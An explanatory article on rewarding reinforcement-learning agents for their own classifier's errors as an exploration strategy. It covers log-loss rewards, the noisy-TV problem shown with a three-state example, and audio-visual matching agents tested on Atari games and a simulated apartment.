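# Rewarding an agent for fooling its own classifier: misclassification rewards in exploration

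## What does it mean to reward an agent for fooling its own classifier?

In reinforcement learning, a misclassification reward is a reward that an agent computes for itself, based on the error of a classifier trained on the agent's own experience. The larger the error, the larger the reward. Researchers use such rewards to make agents explore. Because the agent gets more reward where its classifier does badly, it tends to go where it has learned little. The data it gathers there should correct the classifier, so the reward shrinks and the agent moves on. The idea combines reinforcement learning with training a classifier on labelled examples, which people usually study separately.

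### Reward and exploration

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns to make a series of decisions. The agent receives an observation of its situation and picks an action, and the environment returns a new observation and a number, the reward. The agent's policy gives each action a probability in each situation, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the average total reward. The designer has to specify the reward but doesn't have to specify the right action.

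An agent can learn only from rewards it has received, so it must sometimes try actions whose results it does not know. The usual methods are simple. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the ε-greedy rule and related methods. Under ε-greedy, the agent takes a random action with some small probability ε and otherwise takes the action it currently rates best. Boltzmann exploration instead chooses actions with higher estimated rewards more often.

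Both rules work poorly when rewards are sparse, meaning that the reward is zero for almost every action in almost every situation. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) used a maze of nine rooms built in the video game Doom. The agent could move forward, left or right, or do nothing. It earned 1 for finding a vest in a fixed place and nothing otherwise, and each attempt ended after at most 2,100 steps. From the farthest room, the best route takes about 350 steps. A standard agent with ε-greedy exploration never found the vest from there or from a room 270 steps away. Until the agent first succeeds, every action has earned zero, so it has no evidence that one policy is better than another. Researchers call this the hard exploration problem, and *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025)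 lists ε-greedy and Boltzmann exploration among the strategies that handle it poorly.

One remedy is an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes for itself, as opposed to the extrinsic reward that the task sets. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) gives the usual way of combining them:

r = rᵉ + β rⁱ

Here rᵉ is the extrinsic reward at a given step, rⁱ is the intrinsic reward, and β is a weight the designer chooses. The simplest intrinsic reward is 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has been in a situation, so the reward is large for new situations and close to zero for familiar ones. Counting works poorly with camera images because two frames rarely match exactly. Designers then need a learned model, such as a classifier, to tell familiar situations from new ones.

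### From a mistake to a number

A classifier takes an input and gives a probability to each possible label. The standard measure of its error on one example is the log-loss,

loss = −ln q(y | x)

where x is the input, y the correct label, and q(y | x) the probability that the classifier gave to that label. If the correct label had a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.105. At 0.5 it is 0.693, and at 0.01 it is 4.605. Complete confidence in the correct label costs nothing. At the other end there is no upper limit: each halving of the probability adds another 0.693, and a correct label to which the classifier gave one chance in a million costs 13.8.

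A classifier that spreads its probability evenly over K labels has a loss of ln K, which is 0.693 for two labels and 1.386 for four. The loss rises above that level only when the classifier leans towards a wrong label. When the loss is used as a reward, the agent therefore gets the largest rewards from the classifier's confident mistakes and modest ones from its uncertainty. "Fooling" the classifier means only leading it to make such mistakes, which the agent can do without intending to or having any representation of the classifier.

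### The training loop

In *See, Hear, Explore*, Dean, Tulsiani and Gupta (2020) built a loop of this kind for agents that play Atari video games. Their classifier is a discriminator, which means it classifies inputs by their source. It takes a picture and a short sound clip and outputs the probability, D, that the two come from the same moment of play.

The agent acts, and the game produces a frame and a sound. They are known to be a true pair because the game has just emitted both. The discriminator estimates the probability D that they belong together, and the agent's intrinsic reward for that step is −ln D. The reward is 0.105 if D is 0.9 and 4.605 if D is 0.01.

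Next the discriminator trains on the new data. Dean and colleagues cut the play into stretches of 128 steps. Half the time they train the discriminator on a true pair, and half the time they replace the sound with one drawn at random from the same stretch. Without the swapped pairs, the discriminator could bring its loss to zero by always answering "match". Finally, a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, adjusts the policy to make actions that led to high reward more likely, and the agent goes back to playing.

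In general terms, the loop trains two sets of parameters on the same experience:

- classifier: minimise the average of −ln q(y | x)
- policy: maximise the average of Σ γᵗ · (−ln q(yₜ | xₜ))

The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes rewards at later steps t count for less. The algorithm that trains the policy needs only the reward values, not the details of how the classifier produced them.

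Unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for the same experience changes during training. A chess program gets the same reward for a win throughout training, but here an experience that earned 4.605 may earn 0.105 once the classifier has trained on enough similar examples. A fall in reward may therefore mean either that the classifier has learned or that the agent has stopped finding anything new, so researchers need some outside measure of success. Dean and colleagues train on the intrinsic reward alone and use the game's own score only to judge the result. *PROWL* (2026), a system that rewards a policy for the errors of a model of its environment, tracks how far the policy has moved from a fixed reference policy and how fast the camera turns. The camera measure revealed that a loosely restrained agent was causing errors by swinging the view around rapidly.

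The idea behind the loop predates these systems. *Loss is its own Reward* (2016) proposed that a policy could use the loss to find what the model had yet to learn, stay there until the model had learned it, and then move on. It also cautioned that it might be crucial to reward the progress of learning rather than the size of the loss.

### Labels without a human

Dean and colleagues trained for 200 million frames, far more than anyone could label by hand, so the labels have to come from the agent's own experience. Researchers have found several ways to get them.

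- The label can be the action the agent took, which the classifier of Haber, Mrowca and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents*, infers from what the agent saw before and after it.
- It can be whether a sight and a sound belong together, as in the Atari agents above.
- It can be whether an example came from the agent or from elsewhere, the arrangement in generative adversarial networks, where, as Schmidhuber (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)*, describes them, the label is 1 if an output belongs to a given set and 0 if it does not.
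- It can be which skill the agent was following, where a skill is one of several numbered variants of the policy, and Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, draw the number at random at the start of each attempt.

In every case the training program already has the correct label, because it recorded the action, shuffled the sounds, tracked where the example came from or sampled the skill. Some labels need a little processing first. The agent in the experiments of Haber and colleagues pushes objects with continuous forces, which are not naturally divided into classes. A companion paper, *Emergence of Structured Behaviors from Curiosity-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2018), divides each component of the action into three bins (below −0.1, between −0.1 and 0.1, and above 0.1) and scores the classifier on whether it predicts the correct bin.

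The choice of labels matters because it determines which mistakes the classifier can make, and therefore what the agent is rewarded for. An agent rewarded when its actions are hard to infer may behave quite differently from one rewarded for odd pairings of sight and sound, even in the same room.

### Competing and cooperating

When the reward is −ln q, the policy and the classifier compete, because the policy is trained to raise the same quantity that the classifier is trained to lower. Schmidhuber traces this arrangement to 1990 work on artificial curiosity, in which one network generated outputs, a second learned to predict their effects, and the first maximised the objective that the second minimised.

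Flip the sign and the two cooperate. Eysenbach and colleagues want an agent to acquire a set of distinct skills, so they pay it when the discriminator can tell from the agent's situation s which skill z it is following:

r = ln q(z | s) − ln p(z)

The term p(z) is the probability of drawing that skill. With four equally likely skills, the agent earns 1.281 if the discriminator gives the right skill a probability of 0.9, nothing if it gives 0.25, which is no better than guessing, and −3.219 if it gives 0.01. The change of sign also changes the limits on the reward. A competing agent can earn any amount from one bad enough mistake by its classifier. With K equally likely skills, a cooperating agent can earn at most ln K per step (1.386 here), but it can lose without limit. Eysenbach and colleagues argue that cooperation avoids many of the instabilities of adversarial training. *Discover, Learn,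 and Reinforce* (2025) still uses a reward of this form to produce varied behaviour for training robot models.

The sign of the reward also changes how an untrained classifier affects the agent. *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studied policies that train at the same time as the discriminator that rewards them. It compared this setup with one that used a discriminator from a finished training run and kept the reward formula the same. The gap between the training curves showed that the partly trained discriminator had hindered the policy's learning. Early errors add noise to the reward when the agent needs the classifier to be right, but they are the useful signal for an agent rewarded for fooling it, at least as long as they reflect something the classifier could still learn.

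### Classification error and prediction error

The best-known curiosity methods reward errors in predicting what will happen next, not classification errors. The standard example, from Pathak and colleagues, is easy to mistake for a misclassification reward because it contains a classifier. This classifier infers the agent's action from the frames before and after it, and in doing so learns to represent each frame as 288 numbers that carry information about the agent's actions. A separate network predicts the next frame's 288 numbers from the current ones and the action. The reward is the squared error of that prediction, and the classifier's mistakes don't count toward it. In the Doom maze, the curious agent learned to reach the vest from the room 270 steps away. From the farthest room, it achieved a perfect score in 66% of runs, though each method had only three runs.

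The two kinds of reward are mathematically similar. Murphy writes the prediction-error reward as −ln q(s′ | s, a), the log-loss on the next situation s′ given the current situation s and the action a. If the model's forecast is a bell curve of fixed width around a best guess, this equals the squared error apart from a scale factor and an added constant. In practice, the rewards differ in how much the model has to predict. Even the small greyscale frames in the Doom experiments, 42 pixels by 42, contain 1,764 values, while a classifier of the agent's actions there outputs four probabilities. Pathak and colleagues also tried predicting the pixels directly, but that agent never reached the vest from the farthest room. They give the example of leaves moving in a breeze. No model will predict every leaf's position correctly, so an agent rewarded for pixel errors can keep watching the tree.

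Dean and colleagues argue for classification using the example of a button that plays one of three sounds at random. A model trained to predict the sound keeps failing, so an agent rewarded for the model's errors keeps pressing the button. A discriminator that only judges whether the sound fits the picture can learn that all three do, after which pressing the button brings no reward. This advantage comes from what the discriminator is trained to classify, rather than from classification itself. A classifier that had to name the next sound could achieve an average loss no lower than ln 3, about 1.1, and its agent would keep receiving that much reward on average for every press.

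## Why might seeking out its own errors make a learner better?

An agent that acts at random gathers examples wherever chance takes it, and many of them repeat what its classifier already gets right. An agent that earns reward from the classifier's errors should waste less time. The argument for this has six steps:

1. The classifier has a high log-loss in some part of the environment because it has trained on few examples from there.
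2. The log-loss is the agent's reward, so training adjusts the policy to visit that part more often.
3. Those visits produce new labelled examples, and the classifier trains on them.
4. The classifier's log-loss in that part falls, and the agent's reward there falls with it.
5. Some other part of the environment now gives a higher reward, so the agent moves on to it.
6. After enough rounds, the classifier is accurate everywhere the agent can go.

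The argument depends on four premises:

- The error is reducible, so more examples would lower it.
- The classifier trains on the examples that the agent collects.
- The classifier learns fast enough to remove the reward while the agent still has time to go elsewhere.
- The classifier keeps what it has learned after the agent leaves.

If more examples cannot lower the classifier's error, the agent keeps earning reward in the same place and has no reason to leave. The agent also stays in one place if the classifier learns too slowly. If the classifier trains on other data, the agent's visits do not correct its errors. If the classifier forgets what it learned, it will again make errors about places the agent has left.

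### The 1990 design

Schmidhuber applied this argument in his 1990 work on artificial curiosity, which used two competing networks. A controller chooses actions, and a world model predicts what the agent will observe next. The controller earns reward from the model's errors. According to *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991), the controller should bring about situations that the model predicts badly, and the reward should fall as the model improves. The controller should then get "bored" and turn to parts of the environment that the model still cannot predict.

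The 1990 system also had an output that learned to forecast the size of the world model's error. Training pushed the controller towards actions that maximised this forecast, so the controller could favour a promising action before its result was known.

In *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements*, Schmidhuber (2005) wrote that the design had "implicitly and optimistically assumed" that the predictor would improve wherever its error was high. The 1991 paper had already recognized that an agent wastes training time by exploring what the model has learned or by exploring where the model is unlikely to improve. Rewarding raw error prevents only the first kind of waste, so Schmidhuber proposed in 1991 to reward the model's improvement instead.

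Later systems kept the original assumption. *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) added a reward based on prediction error to the scores of Atari games. The paper acknowledged that this reward treats every wrong prediction as a fault in the model, which is correct only if the environment is deterministic.

### Generative adversarial networks and a betting game

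In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator turns random numbers into outputs such as images, and a discriminator learns to tell them apart from a given set of real examples. Schmidhuber (2019) argues that GANs are a special case of the 1990 design. The generator is the controller, each image is an action, and the discriminator is the world model, which has to predict only whether the image belongs to the set. Each attempt ends after one image, so the generator never has to plan for later steps. The 1990 design also covers sequential data and reinforcement learning, which *Learning One Abstract Bit at a Time Through Self-Invented Experiments* (2022), from Schmidhuber's group, describes as more general cases.

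The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on GANs explains that in the original GAN, the discriminator minimises its average log-loss and the generator maximises the same quantity. This version performs poorly in practice. If the discriminator gives a generated image a probability D of 0.01 of being real, its log-loss on that image is −ln 0.99, or 0.010, and small changes to the image hardly affect it. When D is computed from a score with the usual logistic function, the slope of this loss with respect to the score is also D, or 0.01. The usual remedy is to have the generator maximise ln D, whose slope is 1 − D, or 0.99. The game is then no longer zero-sum, because one network's gain no longer equals the other's loss. An exploring agent can have a similar problem. Where its classifier is confidently right, the reward is close to zero for every action, so the agent has little indication of where to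 find the next error.

A GAN's discriminator also trains on real examples that the generator did not produce, whereas the world model in the 1990 design trains on the results of the controller's actions. People who train GANs usually want the generator, while the self-improvement argument is about getting a better classifier. The success of GANs at producing images is therefore weak evidence for the argument.

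By 1997 Schmidhuber had a different design, in which two policies of the same kind bet against each other. Each could propose an experiment, which was a small program to run, and bet on whether the outcome would be yes or no. The other could decline the bet or accept it by predicting the opposite. The system then ran the program and, as Schmidhuber describes it, moved the money from the surprised loser to the winner. Both policies learned to maximise their money.

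Having two policies bet against each other on an experiment's outcome changes which experiments are worth proposing. If each side stakes 1 and the policy that bets on "yes" is right with probability p, its average gain is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. On a fair coin that is zero, so neither side can expect to profit from noise. If both policies already predict the same outcome, there is no bet. A policy can expect to profit only where it predicts better than its opponent, and only until the opponent catches up. The single-classifier loop has no second predictor to compare with the first, so it cannot distinguish ignorance from chance in this way.

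### Which part of the loss can training remove?

A short calculation separates the two. Let p(y | x) be the true probability of label y for input x, and q(y | x) the classifier's probability. The classifier's average log-loss at x is

−Σ p ln q = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln(p / q)

where each sum runs over the possible labels. The right-hand side comes from adding and subtracting Σ p ln p.

The first term on the right, −Σ p ln p, is the entropy of the label, H. It is zero if the label is certain, ln 2 for a fair coin, and ln K for K equally likely labels. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which measures how far the classifier's probabilities are from the true ones. It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. *Probabilistic Scores of Classifiers, Calibration is not Enough* (2024) calls H the irreducible loss and D the epistemic loss, or the loss due to lack of knowledge.

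For example, suppose one of two labels is correct 70% of the time, so H is 0.611. A classifier that gives that label a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.693, of which 0.082 is divergence. If it gives the label 0.9, the average loss is 0.765 and the divergence is 0.154, so overconfidence is worse here than even odds. Even the best possible prediction, 0.7, has an average loss of 0.611.

The entropy has no effect on how the classifier trains, because no change to the classifier can alter it. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) notes that entropy cancels when one compares two classifiers, provided that the true labels and the weight on each input stay the same. But the policy changes those weights. If the agent spends a share d(x) of its time at x, its average reward is

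Σ d(x) · [H(x) + D(x)]

Training the classifier lowers D. Training the policy changes d, and the policy can raise its reward by going where either D or H is high. Using the log-loss as a reward can therefore train the policy to seek out randomness, even though the same loss trains the classifier only to correct its own errors.

In *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Achiam and Sastry (2017) wanted to reward the divergence D but could not compute it, because the agent does not know the true probabilities. One of their solutions was to leave out the entropy H and use the log-loss, which is a good approximation when H is much smaller than D. Leaving out H would also do no harm if it were the same everywhere and every attempt lasted equally long, since adding a constant to the reward at every step would not then change which policy is best. It becomes a problem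 when some places are noisier than others.

Even the divergence may not shrink to zero. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four causes of prediction error: too few similar examples, randomness, a model that is too limited or lacks necessary information, and training that fails to find the best parameters. Only the shortage of examples makes error useful for guiding exploration. Randomness contributes to H, and so does missing information, because a label that depends on something outside the classifier's input can't be fully predicted from that input. If the classifier is too simple or badly trained, some of D remains however many examples the agent collects.

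### An example with three states

In a simple example, an agent can choose freely among three states, and each visit to a state shows one of two labels. The classifier has no other information and estimates probabilities by counting. If a label has appeared k times in n visits to a state, the classifier gives it a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2). This probability starts at 1/2 and reaches (n + 1)/(n + 2) if the label appears on all n visits.

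The first state always shows the same label, which the classifier does not yet know but can learn. The first visit gives a reward of −ln(1/2), or 0.693, the second gives −ln(2/3), or 0.405, and the third gives 0.288. These rewards equal ln(2/1), ln(3/2), ln(4/3) and so on, so the intermediate numbers cancel in the sum. The total is ln(n + 1) after n visits, or 2.40 after ten.

The second state also always shows the same label, but the agent has already been there 98 times, so the next visit gives a reward of −ln(99/100), or 0.010.

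In the third state the label is a fair coin flip. Its entropy is 0.693, so the expected reward is at least 0.693 at every visit and at least 6.93 over ten visits. With this classifier the expected reward is slightly higher, because the classifier's estimate follows the labels it has seen, and a short run of flips rarely splits evenly.

| | Learnable state | Familiar state | Coin state (average) |
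|---|---|---|---|
| First visit | 0.693 | 0.010 | 0.693 |
| Second visit | 0.405 | 0.010 | 0.752 |
| Third visit | 0.288 | 0.010 | 0.765 |
| Total over ten visits | 2.40 | 0.10 | 7.45 |

Without the coin, the argument works well. An agent that always goes where the average reward is highest visits the learnable state 98 times. By then the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, and the two remaining states give the same average reward.

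With the coin available, a first visit to either the learnable state or the coin gives a reward of 0.693. If the agent tries the learnable state first, its next visit there would give 0.405 while the coin still gives 0.693, so it leaves after one visit. It has no reason to return, because the coin's average reward never falls below 0.693. The classifier's probability for the learnable label therefore stays at 2/3. If the agent tries the coin first, it never has to visit the learnable state. Planning ahead makes no difference, because every visit to the learnable state after the first gives less reward than a visit to the coin. Yet all of the 2.40 in total reward available from the learnable state is reducible error, compared with only 0.52 of the coin's 7.45.

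More generally, a state with a predictable label gives a reward of −ln q, which falls below ln 2 once q exceeds 1/2. An agent that can easily reach a fair coin will therefore leave any such state for the coin once the classifier is more likely right than wrong. If the noisy state has four equally likely labels, the agent leaves even earlier, once q exceeds 1/4. A real agent would not follow these numbers exactly, because it has to estimate the rewards from experience, some of its actions are random, and what its classifier learns in one state may carry over to others.

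Achiam and Sastry argued that noise may do little harm in practice, because intrinsic rewards are mostly useful long before the model is fully trained, and the agent may find the task's own reward before entropy is the only source of intrinsic reward left. In the example, the coin gives the larger reward after a single visit, which leaves the agent no time to find the task's reward. Their argument is stronger when there are many possible labels. With 100 labels and a counting rule that starts from 1/100, the learnable state gives a larger reward than the coin's minimum of 0.693 for its first 98 visits.

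### Where the examples come from, and what the classifier keeps

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, uses a similar example to show why it matters where a learner collects its data. There are two inputs, 0 and 1. At input 0, the label is a new fair coin flip every time. At input 1, the label is always the same hidden bit, which was set by a single earlier coin flip. A million examples from input 0 would teach a learner nothing about the label at input 1, while one example from input 1 reveals it.

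In a noisier version, the label at input 1 usually matches the hidden bit, and a small share η of the examples come from input 1. Young proves that the number of examples a passive learner needs grows in proportion to 1/η. If one example in 10,000 comes from input 1, the passive learner needs tens of thousands of examples, while an agent that went straight to input 1 could learn the same thing from a handful.

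This is a good argument for directed exploration, but in this example a misclassification reward does not direct the agent toward input 1. Before the agent has visited input 1, its expected log-loss there is 0.693, the same as at input 0, so an agent that starts at input 0 can stay there without giving up any expected reward.

Achiam and Sastry's experiments give some evidence that the model has to learn from what the agent collects. They trained agents on five simulated control tasks with sparse rewards, using the log-loss of a model that predicts the next state as an intrinsic reward. Without any intrinsic reward, the median score was zero on every task. With the log-loss reward, the agents performed well on all five. They then froze the model at its random starting parameters, so that the agents still earned reward for its errors but the model never learned from them. Those agents failed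 on most of the tasks, although they could still solve the easiest, driving a car out of a valley. All five tasks had deterministic dynamics, however, so the experiments did not test what happens when some errors are irreducible.

Raw error measures how much the classifier gets wrong, but how quickly it could improve also matters. Schmidhuber pointed out in 1991 that some parts of an environment follow simple rules and others follow rules that are hard to learn. To start with the easy parts, a system needs an estimate of how difficult each part is. An agent guided only by error lacks that estimate, so it could spend most of its training on a difficult part that its classifier will eventually learn and leave easier parts unvisited.

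The reward also doesn't discourage forgetting. In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) observe that it depends only on the agent's latest experience, so the model can get worse at predicting earlier experiences without reducing the agent's reward. Forgetting may even increase the reward, since the agent is rewarded again when it revisits a place its classifier has forgotten. Bhaskara and Wang instead start with a reward for the change in error over everything the agent has seen. Computing this exactly would require running the model over the whole history at every step, so they approximate it by subtracting an estimate of irreducible error from the current error.

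### Active learning and boosting

Concentrating on hard examples is an old idea in supervised learning, where some methods have mathematical guarantees. Boosting builds an accurate classifier out of many simple ones. In AdaBoost, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire developed in the 1990s, the simple classifiers train one after another on the same fixed set of labelled examples. After each round, the algorithm increases the weight of the examples the latest classifier got wrong, so the next classifier concentrates on them. The final prediction is a weighted vote of the simple classifiers.

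If every simple classifier has a weighted error rate of at most 1/2 − γ, then after T rounds the vote misclassifies at most a fraction e^(−2γ²T) of the training examples. With γ = 0.1 and 500 rounds, this fraction is about 0.000045, which is less than one example in a training set of 20,000, so the vote makes no mistakes on it. Accuracy on new examples needs a separate argument. Random labels can break the condition, since a classifier cannot keep beating chance on examples that contradict each other. But the algorithm measures the weighted error in every round, so the failure is visible. It also keeps all the earlier classifiers in the vote, so it does not overwrite what they learned.

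In active learning, the learner chooses which examples to have labelled. Suppose each example is a number between 0 and 1, and its label depends on whether it lies above an unknown threshold. With randomly chosen examples, finding the threshold to within 0.001 takes on the order of 1,000 labels. A learner that always asks about the midpoint of the remaining range needs only ten labels, because each answer halves the range. This guarantee holds only if every answer is correct. More cautious algorithms ask only about examples on which the remaining candidate classifiers disagree, and some provably come close to the best available classifier even when labels are noisy.

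Another approach is to request the label that would give the most information about the model's parameters. The next flip of a coin the learner already knows is fair gives none, so this rule avoids the coin state. But Young shows that an observation can be highly informative about the model and still be worthless for the prediction the learner needs to make, so the best choice depends on that prediction.

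Active learning can specify its goal in advance, as accuracy on a fixed population of examples, and the learner can usually request any example in the pool. An agent in an environment has to learn how to reach a place before it can collect an example there, and the mix of examples on which its classifier trains changes with its policy. Schmidhuber suggested in 1991 that the principle of rewarding improvement could also select training examples for any learning system. For a reward based on raw error, the three-state example rules out a general guarantee of the kind that boosting and active learning offer. In that example, the classifier still gives the learnable label a probability of only 2/3 after a million steps.

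## Can an agent explore by finding sights and sounds its classifier mismatches?

The agent in the three-state example settled on the coin because its classifier had to identify an outcome that nobody could predict. An easier classification task might avoid this problem. Dean and colleagues use a discriminator that only classifies whether a picture and a sound belong together, and they reward the agent with −ln D, where D is the discriminator's probability of a match.

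### Building true and false pairs

The program shrinks each frame to 84 by 84 grey pixels and stacks the four latest frames. A neural network with fixed random weights turns the stack into 512 numbers. The program also reduces the frequency spectrum of the matching sound, which lasts a fifteenth of a second in the Atari games, to 512 numbers. The discriminator takes both sets of numbers and outputs D. The policy receives only the pictures, which makes the comparison with vision-only methods fairer.

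Drawing the false sounds from the same 128-step stretch of play makes the discriminator's task harder. The true sound and its replacement usually come from the same part of the game, so the discriminator can't identify a swap just by detecting a sound from a different level.

Some of these swaps change nothing. If most of the stretch is silent, the program will often replace one silence with another and label the result false. Dean and colleagues therefore weight the loss on each swapped pair:

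loss = −w ln(1 − D), with w = ‖s − s′‖ / (average of ‖s − s′‖)

Here s is the true sound, s′ is its replacement, ‖s − s′‖ is the distance between their sets of 512 numbers, and the average runs over the training batch. If the two sounds are identical, w is zero and the pair has no effect. The weight applies only to the discriminator's training, and the agent's reward remains −ln D.

A short calculation shows why the weight matters. Suppose a picture v comes with a sound s with probability p(s | v), and that sound fills a share p(s) of the stretch. Without the weight, the discriminator's average loss is lowest when

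D = p(s | v) / (p(s | v) + p(s))

In a game that is silent except for a bang on one step in 20, always when the picture shows an explosion, the best D for the explosion is 1/1.05, or 0.952, and the reward is 0.049. For a silent moment, the best D is 1/1.95, or 0.513, and the reward is 0.668. Even after perfect training, the agent would get more reward for silent moments than for explosions. With the weight, swapping silence for silence no longer counts, the best D is 1 in both cases, and both rewards fall to zero. This suggests that the weight is essential, but a reviewer pointed out that Dean and colleagues had not tested the method without it.

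### Is matching easier than predicting?

A future-prediction agent like the one Dean and colleagues used for comparison has to predict all 512 numbers that describe the next picture. The discriminator receives both the picture and the sound, and outputs a single number. Dean and colleagues argue that it can learn to classify all three sounds of their random button as matches.

Matching sights to sounds makes the random button less attractive but not worthless, because the classifier's answer also depends on the false pairs. Suppose the agent presses the button at every step. Every picture in the stretch then shows the button, and the three sounds are equally common, so a swapped sound fits its picture as well as the true one does. The best D is 1/2, and the agent earns 0.693 for every press, indefinitely. Now suppose it presses on one step in ten, the other steps are silent, and all the sounds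 differ equally from each other and from silence. The best D on a press is then 0.74, and the reward is 0.31. The reward per press therefore grows as the agent presses more often. A classifier that had to name the sound would give an average reward of 1.10 per press in either case.

### Results on Atari games

Dean and colleagues trained agents on 12 Atari games, with three runs per game. They compared their method with future prediction and with ensemble disagreement, which rewards the agent when several separately initialised models make different predictions. All agents used the same policy-learning settings, which earlier researchers had tuned for the other two methods.

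The matching agents scored higher than the disagreement agents in 9 of the 12 games and higher than the future-prediction agents in 8. This is encouraging but weak evidence of a general advantage. If two methods were equally good and each game were a coin toss, a given one would win at least 8 of 12 about one time in five. The choice of games also favored the matching agents, since Dean and colleagues left out games without sound, such as Pong, and games with background music, such as Road Runner.

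Dean and colleagues had their clearest success on Gravitar, a space game that is hard to explore. The matching agents explored it well, while the scores of the rival methods barely rose. The researchers suggest that the game's combinations of sight and sound are interesting to predict, even though its movements are dull. Every method failed on the other hard exploration games they tried.

The losses have opposite causes. In Qbert, the character makes the same sound whenever it jumps onto a cube. The discriminator soon learns this and the reward disappears, although a high score requires many more jumps. Atlantis had the same problem. In Space Invaders and Beam Rider, a background sound repeats at fixed intervals and has little to do with what is on the screen, so the discriminator struggles even with ordinary moments and the agent has little reason to look for unusual ones.

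In Alien, the agent learned to cross quickly from one side of the screen to the other again and again, because each crossing triggers a slightly delayed sound that the discriminator has difficulty matching to the picture. Its average final score was 108, against 359 for future prediction. When Dean and colleagues added the two rewards together, the score rose to 593, and the combined reward beat future prediction alone in 10 of the 12 games. They also warn that a robot trained this way might learn to damage its own sensors to create new associations.

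Dean and colleagues tested whether the advantage comes simply from having sound. They gave a future-prediction model both pictures and sound and had it predict both, and it did about as well as the version without sound. They got a similar result on Gravitar with random network distillation, which rewards the agent where a trained network fails to reproduce the output of a fixed random network. These results suggest that sound alone doesn't explain the gain, but they aren't decisive. Pictures and sounds differ in scale and in how often they carry information, which Dean and colleagues say makes them hard to combine in these models, so better scaling might have improved the rival methods.

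They also added random noise to the inputs in three games. Future prediction got much worse in Asterix and Space Invaders, while matching held up better. The noise was everywhere, so the agent could not seek it out or avoid it. The experiment therefore tested whether the reward still works with noise, not whether noise attracts the agent. The same limit applies to their runs in which the game repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time. The results of those runs resembled those of the main experiment.

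### Exploring an apartment

Dean and colleagues also tested the method in Habitat, a simulator of realistic indoor scenes. The simulated apartment they used had 211 locations, and the agent could face four directions in each, for a total of 844 views. It could turn left, turn right or move forward. A fixed source repeatedly played the same audio clip, and the simulator calculated how the clip would sound at the agent's location.

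The matching agent covered the whole apartment about three times faster than the future-prediction agent. Random network distillation achieved similar coverage. The agents differed more in how evenly they spread their visits. During the first 2,000 episodes, the matching agent visited the rarest places about eight times as often as the next-best method. Each method had three runs, each from a different starting point.

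The setting suits the method because it has one apartment and one fixed sound source. The agent's view nearly determines its position, and its position determines what it hears. The discriminator can therefore learn almost every pair of sight and sound, and the pairs it gets wrong are mostly from places the agent has seldom visited. Full coverage of one apartment is also a modest test, and a reviewer of Dean and colleagues' paper asked why random behaviour covered it so well.

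New experiments of this kind face a practical obstacle. *A conceptual framework for learning to listen by reward* (2026) notes that Habitat's simulation of sound in arbitrary rooms depends on an abandoned branch of the software and an archived component without source code. It also finds that reinforcement learning has received much less attention for audio than for vision. Its agent earns a reward for reaching a sound source it has not yet found in that episode. The environment therefore has to keep track of the sources, but the agent gains nothing by staying beside one.

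### Naming the sound

A classifier can also predict which kind of sound will come next. *Noisy Agents* (Gan, Chen and colleagues, 2020; published at a robotics conference in 2022) builds a reward from this task in two stages.

First, the agent collects a small amount of sound from the environment, and an algorithm called K-means sorts it into groups. K-means starts with K centres, assigns each sound to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its sounds, and repeats these steps until the groups stop changing. Each sound's group number becomes its label, so no person has to decide what counts as a shot or an explosion.

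In the second stage, a neural network predicts the group of the sound that will follow the agent's action, and the agent earns reward for the network's error. Because sounds are grouped, the network doesn't have to predict every detail of a sound, but some new sounds earn the agent no extra reward. If a siren first appears late in the game, K-means can only place it in the nearest existing group, and the agent earns nothing extra for finding it if the network already expects that group.

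In a simulated physical environment, the reward led agents to touch objects, which makes sense because collisions reliably produce sound.

### One explosion, two rewards

Suppose an agent fires a missile that hits an enemy ship, and the game plays a bang. The invented probabilities below show how each method would score this moment using log-loss.

The matching discriminator receives the picture of the exploding ship and the bang. Early in training, it gives a probability D of 0.2 that they belong together, so the agent's reward is −ln 0.2, or 1.609. In another training example, the program replaces the bang with the hum of an engine. The discriminator gives this false pair a D of 0.4, and the two sounds differ by 1.5 times the average, so the loss is −1.5 ln 0.6, or 0.766. After enough training, D for the true pair reaches 0.9 and the reward falls to 0.105.

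The naming network must predict the sound's group from the picture before the hit and the agent's action. It assigns probabilities to four groups of sounds: 0.60 to silence, 0.25 to a shot, 0.10 to an engine and 0.05 to an explosion. The bang belongs to the explosion group, so the agent receives a reward of −ln 0.05, or 2.996. Once the network assigns that group a probability of 0.8, the reward falls to 0.223.

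| | Matching: D | Matching: reward | Naming: probability | Naming: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 0.2 | 1.609 | 0.05 | 2.996 |
| After training | 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.8 | 0.223 |

The difference in timing matters more than the difference in these numbers. Suppose the missile hits only half the time, unpredictably, and a miss is silent. The naming network's average loss then can't fall below 0.693, and its agent can keep firing the same shot for that reward. The matching discriminator's input includes the outcome, so it can learn that an exploding ship goes with a bang and an intact one with silence, and its loss can fall close to zero. Matching loses this advantage when the sound arrives late, as it did in Alien.

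### Music, silence and sounds from elsewhere

Silence is the easiest of these cases. In the matching method, the weighting handles it as long as the discriminator can predict from the picture when there will be a sound. In the naming method, silence can form its own group, which the network can learn to predict. Both rewards are then small during a long silent stretch, so an agent gets little guidance towards a distant sound it has never heard.

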